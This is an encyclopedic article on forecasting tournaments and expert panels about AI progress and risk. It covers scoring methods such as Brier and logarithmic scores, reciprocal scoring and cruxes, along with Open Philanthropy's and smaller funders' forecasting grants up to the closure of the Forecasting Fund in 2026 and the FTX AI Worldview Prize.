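# Philanthropically funded forecasting tournaments and expert panels on AI progress and risk

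## How forecasting tournaments and expert panels work

A forecasting tournament is a contest in which people give probabilities for defined future events and earn scores for accuracy. An expert panel is a fixed group of recruited specialists who answer forecasting questions, once or repeatedly. Since 2019, philanthropic funders have paid for both to quantify AI progress and the risk that AI causes a catastrophe. The largest of these funders, Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in November 2025), gave more than $50 million to forecasting before it closed its Forecasting Fund on 30 March 2026. Several of the main exercises come from the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI), a research non-profit that the psychologist Philip Tetlock co-founded. These exercises use methods developed from contests that the US intelligence community sponsored between 2011 and 2015.

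### Scoring a forecast

A forecasting question needs a deadline and criteria clear enough for a third party to settle it. Resolving a question means settling it by those criteria once the outcome is known. In 2011, for example, forecasters gave the probability that Silvio Berlusconi would leave office as Italy's prime minister before 1 January 2012. He resigned that November, so the question resolved "yes".

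After resolution the organisers can compute a Brier score: the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower is better. A forecaster who said 80% for an event that happens scores (1 − 0.8)² = 0.04, and one who said 20% scores (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. Someone who answers 50% to everything always scores 0.25, a useful mark of knowing nothing. (Some of the papers below also add the squared gap for the event *not* happening, which doubles every score. The figures here are halved to match.)

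Under this rule, forecasters get the lowest, and therefore best, expected score by reporting the probability they believe. A forecaster who believes 80% and reports 80% has an expected score of 0.8 × 0.04 + 0.2 × 0.64 = 0.16. Rounding up to 100% raises the expected score to 0.20, because the one miss in five adds a full point. In general, if a forecaster believes *p* and reports *q*, the expected score *p*(1 − *q*)² + (1 − *p*)*q*² is lowest when *q* equals *p*. Statisticians call a scoring rule with this property "proper".

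Forecasters are well calibrated if their stated probabilities match how often events occur, so that about 70% of the events they give a 70% chance happen. Calibration is only part of accuracy. A weather forecaster who gives the yearly average chance of rain every morning is very well calibrated, but the forecasts do not distinguish rainy days from dry ones. The Brier score rewards both calibration and discrimination, which means giving high probabilities to events that happen and low probabilities to events that do not.

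### The origin of the superforecaster

Tetlock's 2005 book *Expert Political Judgment* drew on about 29,000 predictions by 284 specialists. The specialists were overconfident and struggled to beat simple statistical models. But Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues (2014) point out in *Forecasting Tournaments* that the specialists had little reason to do their best, because Tetlock had promised them anonymity and the study had no public winners or losers.

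From 2011 to 2015, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for the US intelligence agencies, ran a forecasting tournament among five university teams. The questions covered topics such as leadership changes, oil prices and naval clashes. According to *Superforecasting* (Schoemaker and Tetlock, 2016), more than 25,000 forecasters made well over a million predictions. The Good Judgment Project, which Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers led, won every year. Its best combined forecasts were on the right side of 50% for 86.2% of all daily forecasts in the first two years, and they beat the simple average of forecasts from untrained people working alone by 60%.

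The project assigned volunteers to conditions at random, so it could also estimate how much each component helped. Tetlock and colleagues attribute roughly 10% of the project's advantage over its rivals to recruiting and keeping better forecasters. Training produced a gain of about 10% over no training, and teams or markets about 10% over working alone. Better statistical aggregation added another 35% over plain averaging. These figures have different baselines, so they can't be added together.

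The training took about 45 minutes and taught people to start from how often similar events had happened before, to average several estimates where they had them, and to watch for overconfidence. Team members swapped news articles and criticised each other's reasoning. After the first year the project put the top 2% of forecasters, 60 people, into five teams of twelve and named them superforecasters. The scores below come from *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) and cover second-year questions that stayed open for at least a month.

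| Group | First week | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.230 | 0.195 | 0.130 |
| Alone, trained | 0.210 | 0.180 | 0.120 |
| Team, no training | 0.190 | 0.160 | 0.080 |
| Team, trained | 0.200 | 0.140 | 0.080 |
| Superforecasters | 0.125 | 0.095 | 0.035 |

Superforecasters were about as accurate in the first week of a question as untrained individuals were in the last week. They also worked much harder, making an average of 7.8 predictions per question, compared with 1.6 for ordinary team members. *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments* (Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues, 2019), a later review of all four years, reports that frequent updating was the strongest single behavioural predictor of accuracy.

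It is harder to say how much of the superforecasters' accuracy comes from talent. They did not slip back towards the average in their second year, which is evidence against luck. But the project had given them both a flattering title and gifted teammates, so the comparison cannot separate the effect of talent from the effects of the title and the team. Mellers and colleagues (2015) conclude in *Identifying and Cultivating Superforecasters* that superforecasters were "partly discovered and partly created".

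Aggregation, which combines many forecasts into one, produced the largest single gain. The simplest method is to take the median. The project's winning formula took the geometric mean of the forecasts' odds and then usually pushed the result towards 0 or 1. For example, forecasts of 60%, 70% and 80% are odds of 1.5, 2.33 and 4 to 1, and their geometric mean is 2.41 to 1, or 71%. Squaring the mean odds gives 5.8 to 1, or 85%. The push makes sense if each forecaster has different evidence, since the group then knows more than its average member. The project estimated the size of the push from data and gave more weight to forecasters with good records and less to old forecasts.

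Two limits of this record matter for AI. First, it takes about 100 questions to tell skill from luck, according to *The Forecasting Proficiency Test*, an essay by a former participant. Results on a single question can mislead. For example, trained teams scored worse than untrained individuals on a question about lethal clashes at sea, which resolved "yes" when a Chinese fisherman killed a South Korean coast guard officer in December 2011. Second, the questions in the first two years stayed open for 102 days on average and 418 at most. Superforecasters are therefore generalists with a proven record on short-run, mostly geopolitical questions, and it is unknown whether their skill carries over to questions about AI in 2050 or 2100. Later exercises often compare them with domain experts, whom the organisers choose for their knowledge of the subject.

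### Why long-run risk resists scoring

One forecaster might put the chance of an AI catastrophe by a certain date at 3%, while another puts it at 0.4%. Specialists and superforecasters disagreed in a similar way in FRI's 2022 tournament on existential risk. If the date passes without a catastrophe, an outcome to which the first forecaster gave 97% and the second 99.6%, the evidence favours the second by only 0.996/0.97, or about 1.03 to 1. An observer who initially trusted both equally should then be 50.7% confident in the second. Reaching odds of 20 to 1 would take about 113 similar, independent questions, all resolving without the event. If the catastrophe did occur, the evidence would favour the first forecaster by 7.5 to 1, but it would be of little use if the catastrophe were human extinction.

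Even when the rare event does happen, the Brier score hardly separates the two forecasters (0.94 against 0.99). Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, recommend a logarithmic score instead, which is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to the actual outcome. If the event happens, the 3% forecast scores −3.5, the 0.4% forecast scores −5.5, and a forecast of zero scores minus infinity. This penalizes underestimating the risk more heavily, but only if the event occurs. If it does not, the two logarithmic scores differ by about 0.026, which is the same 1.03 to 1 ratio expressed as a logarithm.

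Small probabilities are also hard to elicit. People tend to ignore a remote possibility until a question draws attention to it, and then to overweight it. Ezra Karger, an economist and FRI's research director, said in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that "we don't know how to elicit forecasts in low-probability domains". A forecaster who must wait until 2070 for a score also gets no feedback to learn from and has little incentive to put in effort. In Tetlock's early data, accuracy fell off fastest among experts with one big theory who made long-range forecasts in their own field. Tetlock thought this was because distant feedback had left them free to follow the theory.

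### Predicting other forecasters

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock propose two alternatives to waiting for long-range forecasts to resolve: asking about early-warning signs that can be checked within a few years, and scoring intersubjective accuracy, which is skill at predicting what other forecasters will say. The researchers regard intersubjective accuracy as a "silver standard", to be trusted only as far as tests against real outcomes support it.

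In reciprocal scoring, the organisers split strong forecasters into two teams that cannot communicate, and each person predicts the other team's median forecast. If the five members of team B give 0.5%, 1%, 2%, 4% and 10% for a catastrophe by 2100, their median is 2%. A member of team A who predicted 3% is off by one percentage point, and one who predicted 10% is off by eight. With a squared penalty, the second person's penalty is 64 times as large as the first's. Both learn their scores that day, without having to wait until 2100.

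Rewarding forecasters for matching each other's answers does not by itself give them a reason to seek the truth. *Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021), a project funded by Open Philanthropy and IARPA, describes three players who must estimate pandemic deaths over the next century and win a prize only if their answers match. They can all say 0 without thinking, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after serious modelling. Each outcome is stable because nobody gains by deviating alone. The low-effort outcomes disappear if everyone knows that at least one player will do the serious work regardless, and if everyone expects serious work to lead to the same answer. The method therefore relies on superforecasters, whose reputations make the first assumption plausible. The second is much more doubtful for AI risk, where well-informed people who have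 worked hard on the question still disagree widely.

Experimental evidence for reciprocal scoring is encouraging over short horizons. In June 2021 Karger and colleagues asked 1,284 online participants to forecast ten quantities for 30 June, such as oil prices, temperatures and COVID-19 cases. They offered one group prizes for closeness to the actual outcome (ordinary scoring) and another for closeness to a superforecaster panel's forecasts (reciprocal scoring). They told a third group that prizes would be awarded by lottery. On the main measure of error, the first two groups were indistinguishable (−0.53 and −0.52, where lower is better), and both beat the lottery group (−0.34). On a second measure, covering the whole range of each forecast, reciprocal scoring did slightly worse than ordinary scoring. All ten questions resolved within weeks, so the experiment is weak evidence about how well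 reciprocal scoring works for forecasts about 2100.

The method may reward knowledge of the consensus rather than the truth, and a second study by the same group gives some support to this objection. In August 2020, two separate teams of a dozen accomplished forecasters estimated how various policies would change US deaths from COVID-19. The teams ranked the policies in much the same order (a rank correlation of 0.83), but their agreement gave no sign that both were greatly underestimating deaths. Their median forecast for deaths in 2020 without any new policy was about 280,000, and the actual count was just under 379,000. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, with only a 5% chance of more than 300,000, but the count had reached 317,000 by the end of September.

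Afterwards, 19 of the forecasters filled in an anonymous questionnaire. Seven admitted that they had sometimes reported something other than their exact belief, though by only 15% on average. Seven also said they had treated their own team's median as a good guide to the other team's, even if it was inaccurate. Private knowledge poses a related problem, because a forecaster who has read something that nobody else has read does better to leave it out. The designers' remedy is to use large teams. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the same document, the chance that all of them miss it is 0.5%. Large teams do not help with an assumption that everyone shares, and Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock concede that agreement between teams does not guarantee truth.

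### Conditional forecasts and cruxes

A conditional forecast gives the probability of one event if another event or policy occurs. The difference between forecast deaths with and without a mask mandate reflects more than the mandate's effect, because governments are more likely to impose mandates when an epidemic is bad. A forecaster may therefore rightly expect more deaths with a mandate while believing that masks save lives. Questions about AI regulation have the same problem, since strict laws are more likely in futures where AI already looks dangerous. Karger and colleagues address this by telling forecasters to assume that the policy takes effect immediately, with everything else unchanged, and comparing the answer with a baseline forecast.

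Conditional forecasts can also locate the source of a disagreement. A crux is a question whose answer would shift one side's view of a larger question and so narrow the gap between them. For example, a worried forecaster might put the chance of catastrophe at 10% and a sceptic at 1%. The worried forecaster thinks there is a 60% chance that AI systems will pass some test of dangerous autonomy by 2030, and would move to 16% if they do and 1% if they do not. The sceptic gives the same event a 5% chance, and would move to 10.5% or 0.5%. Weighted by the probability of each result, each forecaster's two conditional estimates must average to their starting estimate. Either result would narrow the nine-point gap, to 5.5 points if the systems pass and to half a point if they do not. This is possible because the two sides disagree about how likely the systems are to pass. If they gave that the same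 probability and the worried forecaster stayed above the sceptic either way, neither could expect the answer to bring them closer on average.

Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock suggest picking such questions in advance using an "Evidence Ratio", which is the difference between the average forecast if the answer is "yes" and the average if it is "no", divided by how much forecasters typically disagree in each case. In their illustration, a question about AI's skill at software engineering scores well as a guide to AI catastrophe, while a question about whether the Red Sox win the World Series scores close to zero.

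### Four formats

Tournaments and panels have two close relatives, the one-off survey and the prediction market. The usual differences are these:

| Format | Who answers | What earns money or standing | Written reasons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tournament | Open entrants or invited forecasters, over weeks or years | Accuracy, through prizes or rankings | Often, especially in teams |
| Expert panel | A fixed group of specialists, sometimes with superforecasters alongside | Mostly taking part; sometimes accuracy too | Usually |
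| One-off survey | A sample of a profession, once | Taking part, if anything | Seldom more than a comment |
| Prediction market | Anyone willing to trade | Profit on correct bets | None needed; the price is the forecast |

The distinctions between these formats are loose. The Good Judgment Project paid its volunteers a flat $150 after the first year and $250 after the second, regardless of accuracy, and used leaderboards to encourage competition. A panel that returns to the same questions can show how opinion changes over time, which a single survey cannot. In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Karger gives as his model for this the Survey of Professional Forecasters, which has collected regular forecasts of inflation, growth and unemployment since the 1960s.

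An advantage of prediction markets is that their prices move with the news, but nobody could collect on a bet that humanity will go extinct. For existential risk, Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock prefer to ask people for probabilities directly, partly because this tends to be more accurate than markets on questions that run for months or years, and partly because it better identifies skilled forecasters.

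Written reasons matter most to the people meant to use the forecasts. The intelligence tournaments scored probabilities but did not examine the quality of the explanations behind them. Karger thinks this is one reason officials have been slow to adopt such forecasts. In his view, it is hard to defend a decision with a "black box number" from strangers recruited online, and much easier to cite analysts who can say which mechanisms they think are at work.

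## Open Philanthropy's forecasting grants, 2015 to 2026

Open Philanthropy began funding forecasting in 2016, when it gave Tetlock $500,000 to spend on his forecasting work as he saw fit. The grant was not related to AI. Open Philanthropy had contacted Tetlock to ask about his funding after he used Twitter in December 2015 to gauge interest in the Alpha Pundit Challenge, a plan to turn well-known commentators' vague predictions into numerical forecasts. The other project under discussion would have asked experts on both sides of a polarised issue, such as the 2010 US health-care reform, to write forecasting questions about it and then answer them.

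Open Philanthropy called the award speculative and "a one-off grant" outside its focus areas. It worried that Tetlock would have little time for the work and that other donors might have paid for it anyway. It also forecast a 50% chance that the Alpha Pundit Challenge, or something like it, would convert at least five more predictions by the end of 2016.

More money followed within two years. Open Philanthropy's *Making Conversations Smarter, Faster* grant (2017) provided $1,550,000 for Tetlock, Mellers and the psychologist Daniel Kahneman to develop a system that would reward good reasoning in a group, for example in a policy debate. They hoped to find "super analysts", people unusually good at telling strong arguments from weak ones, much as the earlier tournaments had found superforecasters. (It is unclear whether the $1,550,000 includes $250,000 that the funder added in February 2019.)

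### The grants

The table lists dated grants labeled as forecasting in the records of Open Philanthropy or of Good Ventures, a foundation that makes grants on Open Philanthropy's recommendation.

| Date | Recipient | Purpose | Amount |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | Philip Tetlock, University of Pennsylvania | Unrestricted forecasting work | $500,000 |
| 2017 | University of Pennsylvania | Making Conversations Smarter, Faster | $1,550,000 |
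| July 2019 | Metaculus | AI forecasting tournament | $100,000 |
| March 2021 | Hypermind | AI forecasting tournament | $121,124 |
| 2021 | University of Pennsylvania | Geopolitical forecasting research | $132,181 |
| August 2021 | UC Berkeley | Course development by Jacob Steinhardt | $53,983 |
| September 2021 | ARLIS, University of Maryland | Two forecasting platforms for policymakers | $7,993,780 |
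| October 2021 | University of Pennsylvania | Planning a forecasting tournament | $275,000 |
| May 2022 | Metaculus | Platform development | $5,500,000 |
| December 2022 | FRI | Science of forecasting | $6,305,675 |
| April 2023 | Metaculus | Platform development | $3,000,000 |
| November 2023 | FRI | Analysis of historical forecasts | $60,000 |
| April 2024 | Metaculus | Platform development | $2,750,000 |
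| May 2024 | Sage | Forecasting software | $550,000 |
| August 2024 | RAND Corporation | Forecasting platform | $3,400,000 |
| September 2024 | Mantic | Research on AI forecasters | $610,000 |
| February 2025 | FRI | General support | $10,080,000 |

These grants total $43.0 million, and four smaller awards add $614,000. FRI received two of the smaller awards, $150,000 for a project with forecasters who disagree about AI and a $75,000 prize for its write-up of the 2022 tournament. FutureSearch, which builds AI forecasting systems, received $356,000 to automate the writing of forecasting questions, and the International Institute for Strategic Studies received $33,000 for a session at the 2025 Munich Security Conference.

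About 90% of the combined $43.6 million went to three lines of work. FRI, a research institute, received $16.7 million. Metaculus, a public website, received $11.4 million, and the Maryland and RAND platforms, an attempt to supply forecasts to the US government, received $11.4 million between them. The programme therefore depended heavily on the success of these three.

### The AI governance team's grants

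Open Philanthropy had no dedicated forecasting staff until 2023. *New Grantmaking Program* (Tereick, 2024), which announced a separate forecasting team, says the AI governance team under Luke Muehlhauser had handled the work until then. This helps explain how forecasting grants that began with political debate came to include AI. In 2019 Metaculus, a website where the public posts forecasts, received a $100,000 contract for work on the future of machine learning. A second contract, reproduced in Longterm Wiki's *Hypermind — AI Forecasting Tournament*, paid the forecasting company Hypermind to work with Metaculus on a tournament about AI hardware, benchmark performance, research trends and economic impact.

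The team's largest grant, almost $8 million over two years, went to the Applied Research Laboratory for Intelligence and Security (ARLIS) at the University of Maryland to build two platforms that Open Philanthropy said would "help answer questions for policymakers". Open Philanthropy also funded follow-up work that year to a report by Michael Horowitz, a professor at the University of Pennsylvania, on how numerical forecasts could improve US government decisions.

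ARLIS and the software company Cultivate Labs founded INFER (Integrated Forecasting and Estimates of Risk) in 2022. It began with a public site, and its successor, the RAND Forecasting Initiative, says the plan was to expand later to classified government networks. The policy research organisation RAND and Cultivate Labs rebranded the platform in February 2024, and RAND launched the initiative that September, according to the RAND Forecasting Initiative's *RAND's 2024 Forecasting Impact Overview* (2024).

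RAND received $3.4 million from Open Philanthropy the month before the launch. Formally, the money was a gift for RAND's president, Jason Matheny, to spend at his discretion. He chose to spend it on a forecasting platform for professional forecasters and RAND staff, according to Good Ventures' *RAND Corporation — Forecasting Platform*. The original two-year grant had ended by then, so the government-facing work continued with a new host and further funding from Open Philanthropy.

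Metaculus received its first large grant in May 2022. According to Good Ventures' *Metaculus — Platform Development*, the aim was to give Open Philanthropy, its grantees and others better planning tools in areas such as extreme risks from AI and synthetic pathogens. The next two grants, in April 2023 and April 2024, had a similar rationale. In *Metaculus — Platform Development (2024)*, Open Philanthropy said it believed more accurate forecasts on AI and biosecurity would help organisations make better decisions. The grants mainly funded the platform, and Open Philanthropy did not tie them to particular forecasts about AI.

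### From a planning grant to FRI

FRI grew out of a much smaller award. In October 2021 Open Philanthropy gave the University of Pennsylvania $275,000 for a team under Tetlock to plan a possible large tournament in detail. The purpose, according to Open Philanthropy's *University of Pennsylvania — Forecasting Tournament Planning*, was to learn how to obtain accurate forecasts about "distant and sometimes hard-to-define events".

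The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT), a contest about threats to human survival, ran from June to October 2022. Its timing and subject suggest that it was the tournament the Pennsylvania team had been planning. Two months after it ended, Open Philanthropy made two grants to FRI totaling $6,305,675 over three years, as updated in June 2023. The grants were for a new forecasting platform and experiments comparing forecasting techniques. Open Philanthropy said the support followed the 2021 planning work by Tetlock, who was by then FRI's chief scientist.

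FRI's chief executive, who co-founded the institute with Tetlock and others, wrote in a reply to the 2026 essay *Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* that the institute was "a little over 3 years" old. That puts its start around the time of the December 2022 grants. In a little over a year, a planning project inside a university had become an independent non-profit with three years of funding.

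In February 2025 Open Philanthropy gave the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI) $10,080,000, again as two grants over three years, raising the average grant funding from $2.1 million a year to about $3.4 million. Open Philanthropy's *Forecasting Research Institute — General Support* says the money is for studying the methodological problems of forecasting existential risk, estimating the risks themselves, and looking for early warning signals of the kind Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock had proposed. If the three years run from the award date, this funding lasts until early 2028, nearly two years after the fund's closure.

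### A team of two

Benjamin Tereick, who had worked on forecasts of existential risk at the Global Priorities Institute, joined Open Philanthropy in August 2023 to lead its forecasting work. Javier Prieto moved from the AI governance team, and by January 2024 both were working on forecasting full-time. Open Philanthropy announced forecasting as an official focus area on 19 February 2024.

The gap before Tereick's arrival may have slowed the grants. A commenter on the forum version of the announcement, *New Open Philanthropy Grantmaking Program*, recalled Muehlhauser saying in January 2023 that there would be no new forecasting grants until someone filled the position. Metaculus still received $3 million that April.

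The new team's main goal was to improve high-stakes decisions. Tereick wanted to fund projects that would persuade decision-makers to adopt forecasting, and projects that would supply accurate forecasts on questions that could influence their decisions. He said he was unsure which kinds of project would work best and expected to try several. The team would also run Open Philanthropy's internal forecasting. In the comments, Tereick confirmed that Open Philanthropy had made earlier grants partly to inform its own decisions.

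He also wrote that if the programme looked like a success in five to ten years, careful thought about how forecasts add value to decisions would probably have played a crucial part. The fund closed after just over two years.

During those two years the team's interests moved towards AI systems that make forecasts themselves. Open Philanthropy's *Mantic — AI Forecasting Research* describes a grant to improve the forecasting ability of large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots, and to apply it to AI governance. The team's last open call, Coefficient Giving's *Request for Proposals*, offered a total of $8–10 million for work on AI that forecasts and AI that supports sound reasoning, such as fact-checkers or tests of whether a model flatters its users. Its main authors, Tereick and Prieto, expected AI forecasters to soon match or beat the best human ones at much lower cost.

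The authors also wanted forecasts to be relevant enough to affect what people do. If a candidate's chance of winning an election rises from 45% to 60%, for example, most people may have no reason to act differently. The authors preferred conditional forecasts, such as the emissions that would follow from a particular carbon tax, and forecasts of detailed local events. They also asked for tools that explain the reasoning behind a forecast.

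### What the totals count

Before Open Philanthropy changed its name in November 2025, its *Forecasting* page showed a total of 31 grants worth more than $44 million. The awards in the table above add up to nearly that much, so the grants missing from it must have been few or small at that point. One of the missing grants, from August 2020, was for Horowitz's research. According to the page, the funder's forecasting grants began in 2015, though the earliest award in the table resulted from the conversations with Tetlock that began in December of that year.

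By the time the fund closed, its total had passed $50 million. One commenter counted $15.9 million in grants from the fund in 2025 alone, including two to FRI totaling $10.1 million. If that count is right, most of the remaining $5.8 million is missing from the table, and that money would account for most of the rise from $44 million to more than $50 million.

In February 2024, before the 2024 and 2025 grants, Tereick estimated that forecasting had received about 1% of Open Philanthropy's total spending so far. The table's grants up to then add up to $25.6 million, which at 1% would imply total giving of about $2.6 billion.

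All these figures depend on what the funder labels as forecasting. For instance, the funder originally listed the $100,000 Metaculus contract under AI risk and now lists it under forecasting. Tereick said in the same discussion that his team had relabelled a number of older grants. Open Philanthropy also gave Sage, a non-profit, two grants of $550,000 each, one for forecasting software and the other for public explainers of what AI can do.

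*Forecasting is Way Overrated, and We Should Stop Funding It* gives a much larger figure, "near $100M". This is a rough estimate of all forecasting money from the effective altruism movement, a network of donors and researchers who try to do the most good per dollar, so it includes funders other than Open Philanthropy. It also covers the prediction market Manifold, which Open Philanthropy did not fund. At least one of the essay's supporting claims was wrong. The essay listed the Swift Centre, a forecasting organisation, as receiving millions, but the Centre replied that it had not, and the essay's author accepted the correction.

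### The closure of the fund

Applications for the $8–10 million call closed on 6 February 2026. On 25 February, Coefficient Giving announced that it was winding down the Forecasting Fund. It would still assess the proposals it had received but expected to support fewer projects than planned. The fund became inactive on 30 March.

Coefficient Giving has published no reason for closing the fund, either in the February notice or on the fund's page. On that page, it adds only that it will "continue to make key forecasting grants through other funds", such as Navigating Transformative AI, its fund for work on the risks of advanced AI. People had argued publicly for years about whether forecasting deserved the money, but Coefficient Giving has published nothing linking the closure to that debate. It solicited proposals until three weeks before the announcement, which suggests that the closure was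 not planned long in advance, though the staff who wrote the call for proposals may not have made the decision.

Some grantees lost support. Nuño Sempere, who writes a forecasting newsletter, reported in *AI 2040, forecasting founders, capital allocation, the end of OpenPhilanthropy's forecasting programme* (2026) that a grant related to it would not be renewed. The change may matter less for work on AI, because the funder's AI-risk budget was already paying for forecasting. From that budget, Open Philanthropy had given FRI $1,071,000 over two years for a panel of AI experts to forecast harmful capabilities and signs of progress, and had given Metaculus $532,400 for tournaments between LLMs and human forecasters. FRI received a further $100,000 for a test of LLMs' forecasting ability, built with Steinhardt's laboratory, according to Good Ventures' *Forecasting Research Institute* grant record.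 Forecasting projects now have to compete with other work on AI risk for funding, and general research on forecasting methods no longer has its own fund.

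## Forecasting grants from smaller funders

### Who paid for the 2022 tournament

In its report on the XPT, FRI thanks the Long-Term Future Fund (LTFF) and the Musk Foundation, Elon Musk's charitable foundation. The LTFF pooled donations from the effective altruism movement and made mostly small grants to reduce existential risk. Open Philanthropy gave no money specifically for running the tournament, according to *Announcing the Winners of the 2023 Open Philanthropy AI Worldviews Contest* (Schukraft, 2023).

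Ezra Karger, Pavel Atanasov and Philip Tetlock asked the LTFF for $572,000. Bergal, Habryka and colleagues (2021) report in *July 2021* that the fund paid $200,000 and another donor, whom they do not name, covered the remaining $372,000. The acknowledgment in FRI's report makes the Musk Foundation the most likely candidate, and if so, it paid almost two-thirds of the budget.

The $200,000 was the LTFF's largest grant in that round and about a fifth of the total. Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, thought the tournament's main value would be risk estimates that outsiders found credible because of Tetlock's reputation. She guessed that the best existing estimates were the philosopher Toby Ord's in his book *The Precipice*. The three applicants knew less about existential risk than about forecasting, so she asked Max Daniel, who chaired a sister fund, to check in with them and introduce them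 to people in the field.

The LTFF had ties to Open Philanthropy. Bergal worked there, though she wrote her grant reports in a personal capacity. *EA Funds organisational update* reports that Open Philanthropy had supported EA Funds, the LTFF's parent body, and that the two organisations had a history of overlapping staff. Open Philanthropy made its planning grant to Tetlock's university about three months after the LTFF's decision, so the grant either added to a project that already had backing or was meant to prepare for a larger one.

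Founders Pledge, a charity that advises entrepreneurs who have promised to give away part of their wealth, also supported work on the tournament's methods. After evaluating Tetlock's work in November 2020, it helped pay for *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, in which Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock argue for early-warning questions and reciprocal scoring. Founders Pledge does not give the amount in *Re-evaluating Prof. Philip Tetlock's forecasting work on existential risk*, but it writes there that it had thought it highly likely that the project would find no usable tools for forecasting global catastrophes.

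After the paper appeared, Founders Pledge reviewed the work again and kept recommending it to its members, but no longer thought its value depended on forecasting decades ahead. It now reasoned that a government could ask superforecasters during a pandemic what each policy would do over the next few months, and a charity could ask them how much a grant would reduce a long-term risk. It also noted that the British and American governments were taking up crowd forecasting again, using the older methods. It took this as a sign that someone might use the research, and that the newer methods still needed donors.

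Open Philanthropy had already supported Tetlock's general forecasting work in 2016. Early on, the smaller funders supported the use of forecasting on existential risk and paid for tools.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's bets on people and tools

In March 2019 the LTFF made four grants related to forecasting, totaling $197,000 of the $875,150 it granted in that round. One gave Anthony Aguirre $70,000 to expand Metaculus, four months before Open Philanthropy's first contract with the site. Metaculus then had about 10,000 registered users, who had made more than 120,000 predictions.

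Aguirre had asked for $150,000. Oliver Habryka, the fund manager who recommended the grant, explains in EA Funds' *April 2019* (2019) that he was not confident enough to pay the full amount. Nobody worked on Metaculus full-time, and he doubted it would succeed without a dedicated leader. He hoped the money would help to hire one. The LTFF gave Aguirre another $65,000 a year later to make the site useful to effective altruist and other organisations, according to EA Funds' *April 2020* (2020). Open Philanthropy's first platform grant to Metaculus, in May 2022, was about 40 times as large as these two grants combined. It is hard to tell how much the early money contributed to the site's later growth.

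Another $70,000 went to the programmer Ozzie Gooen, who had already received $20,000, to hire an engineer for a forecasting application called Foretold. It let people enter a whole distribution, such as how likely an event was in each of the next 20 years, rather than the single probability used by most forecasting sites at the time. Habryka mainly worried that nobody would use it. An earlier site, PredictionBook, had struggled to attract forecasters, and so had Gooen's own Guesstimate, a spreadsheet in which each cell is a probability distribution. According to Longterm Wiki, Gooen now directs the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute (QURI) and leads work on Squiggle, a programming language for estimates.

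The other two grants made that March supported individuals more than projects. Jacob L. received $27,000 for living costs and travel after leaving a master's degree to build a private platform giving AI safety researchers access to skilled forecasters. Tegan McCaslin received $30,000 for independent research on AI forecasting and strategy. Habryka recommended her grant to give a trusted researcher time to find the right job. He had read only a little of her research and said it was not his reason for the recommendation.

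The LTFF later supported research by Nuño Sempere, who co-founded the forecasting group Samotsvety and now runs Sentinel, a service that watches for early signs of global catastrophe. It also gave Solomon Sia $71,000 to advise on changing US rules on prediction markets, according to *Long Term Future Fund*, a wiki page that quotes the blog Astral Codex Ten.

### The Survival and Flourishing Fund

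The Survival and Flourishing Fund (SFF) holds little money of its own. It collects applications, a changing group of assessors evaluates them, and donors then pay for the grants it recommends. The main donor is Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype. The Survival and Flourishing Fund publishes its recommendations, which include these grants to forecasting organisations:

| Recipient | What it does | Grants |
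|---|---|---|
| Manifold Markets | Prediction market using play money | $343,000 (2022), $1,241,000 (2023) |
| Metaculus | Public forecasting site | $750,000 (2025) |
| QURI | Software for making estimates | $200,000 (2020), $461,000 (2022), $62,000 (2024) |
| Sage | Forecasting tools and explainers about AI | $170,000 (2025), $298,000 (2026) |
| Social Science Prediction Platform | Collects forecasts of research results | $346,000 (2022) |
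| Sentinel | Early warning of catastrophes | $131,000 (2024) |

The grants total about $4.0 million, of which Manifold received almost 40%. All of them were for general support, so the recipients could decide how to spend the money, and it is difficult to credit a particular result to a particular grant.

A broader definition of forecasting would make the total much higher. The SFF recommended another $3.3 million between 2024 and 2026 for the AI Futures Project, which wrote the *AI 2027* scenario, and about $1.7 million since 2019 for AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers. Both groups publish forecasts, but running tournaments is not their main work.

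In 2026 Dustin Moskovitz, whose fortune also funds Good Ventures, joined Tallinn as a donor. Moskovitz contributed $291,000 of that year's grant to Sage and Tallinn contributed $7,000, so most of this smaller funder's grant came from the same source as the largest funder's money.

### The FTX Future Fund and its AI Worldview Prize

The cryptocurrency exchange FTX launched its philanthropic Future Fund in February 2022. According to Longterm Wiki's *Announcing the Future Fund*, the fund planned to spend hundreds of millions of dollars through grants, investments and "regrants", which other people would award from budgets the fund gave them.

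On 23 September 2022, the Future Fund offered prizes of up to $1.5 million for arguments that would change its mind about AI. Beckstead, leopold and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Announcing the Future Fund's AI Worldview Prize* that the fund's spending on AI rested on difficult judgment calls that outsiders had not examined enough. They thought the whole concern with AI might be "a misguided sideshow", or that the fund might not be worried enough. Either conclusion would redirect hundreds of millions of dollars.

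The rules specified payments for changing three probabilities, two of them about the arrival of artificial general intelligence (AGI). The fund defined AGI as AI that would change the world as profoundly as a program able to do any human job for $25 an hour or less.

| Claim | Starting probability | $500,000 for moving it to | $1.5 million for moving it |
|---|---|---|---|
| If AGI arrives by 2070, humans lose control of it and go extinct or drastically curtail their future potential | 15% | 7% or 35% | Below 3% or above 75% |
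| AGI arrives by 1 January 2043 | 20% | 10% or 45% | Below 3% or above 75% |
| AGI arrives by 1 January 2100 | 60% | 30% | Not offered |

Entrants needed a stronger argument to win by raising the first probability than by lowering it. Moving it from 15% to 7% divides the odds by 2.3, while moving it from 15% to 35% multiplies them by 3.1. The $1.5 million prize required dividing the odds by 5.7 or multiplying them by 17.

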